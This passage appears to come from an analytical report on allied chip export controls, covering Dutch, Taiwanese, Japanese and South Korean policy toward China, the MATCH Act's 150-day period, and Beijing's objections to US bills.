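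The Dutch government has objected to the bill on ASML's behalf. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so it has good reason to object whether or not Washington bargains over chips. The Netherlands had been tightening its own controls before the truces, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences for more measuring and inspection equipment.

Taiwan also tightened its controls while Washington was bargaining. In June 2025, the month of the London talks, it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted organisations. Japan's main controls on chipmaking equipment date from 2023. In South Korea, the clearest recent response came from chipmakers, which halted some shipments to China after BIS's November 2026 rule, but their decision is weak evidence of government policy.

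None of the four governments is known to have relaxed a chip control because of the truces, or to have cited the truces as a reason for refusing a new control. The warning that American bargaining would make allies less cooperative therefore remains a prediction. The MATCH Act's 150-day period could test it, although a government that refused to align its controls might only be protecting its companies' sales.

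Beijing has objected to the bills too. In July, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said "arbitrary disruption" of global supply chains would serve nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the bills become law, Chinese negotiators will no longer be able to get every American chip control lifted by persuading only the president.
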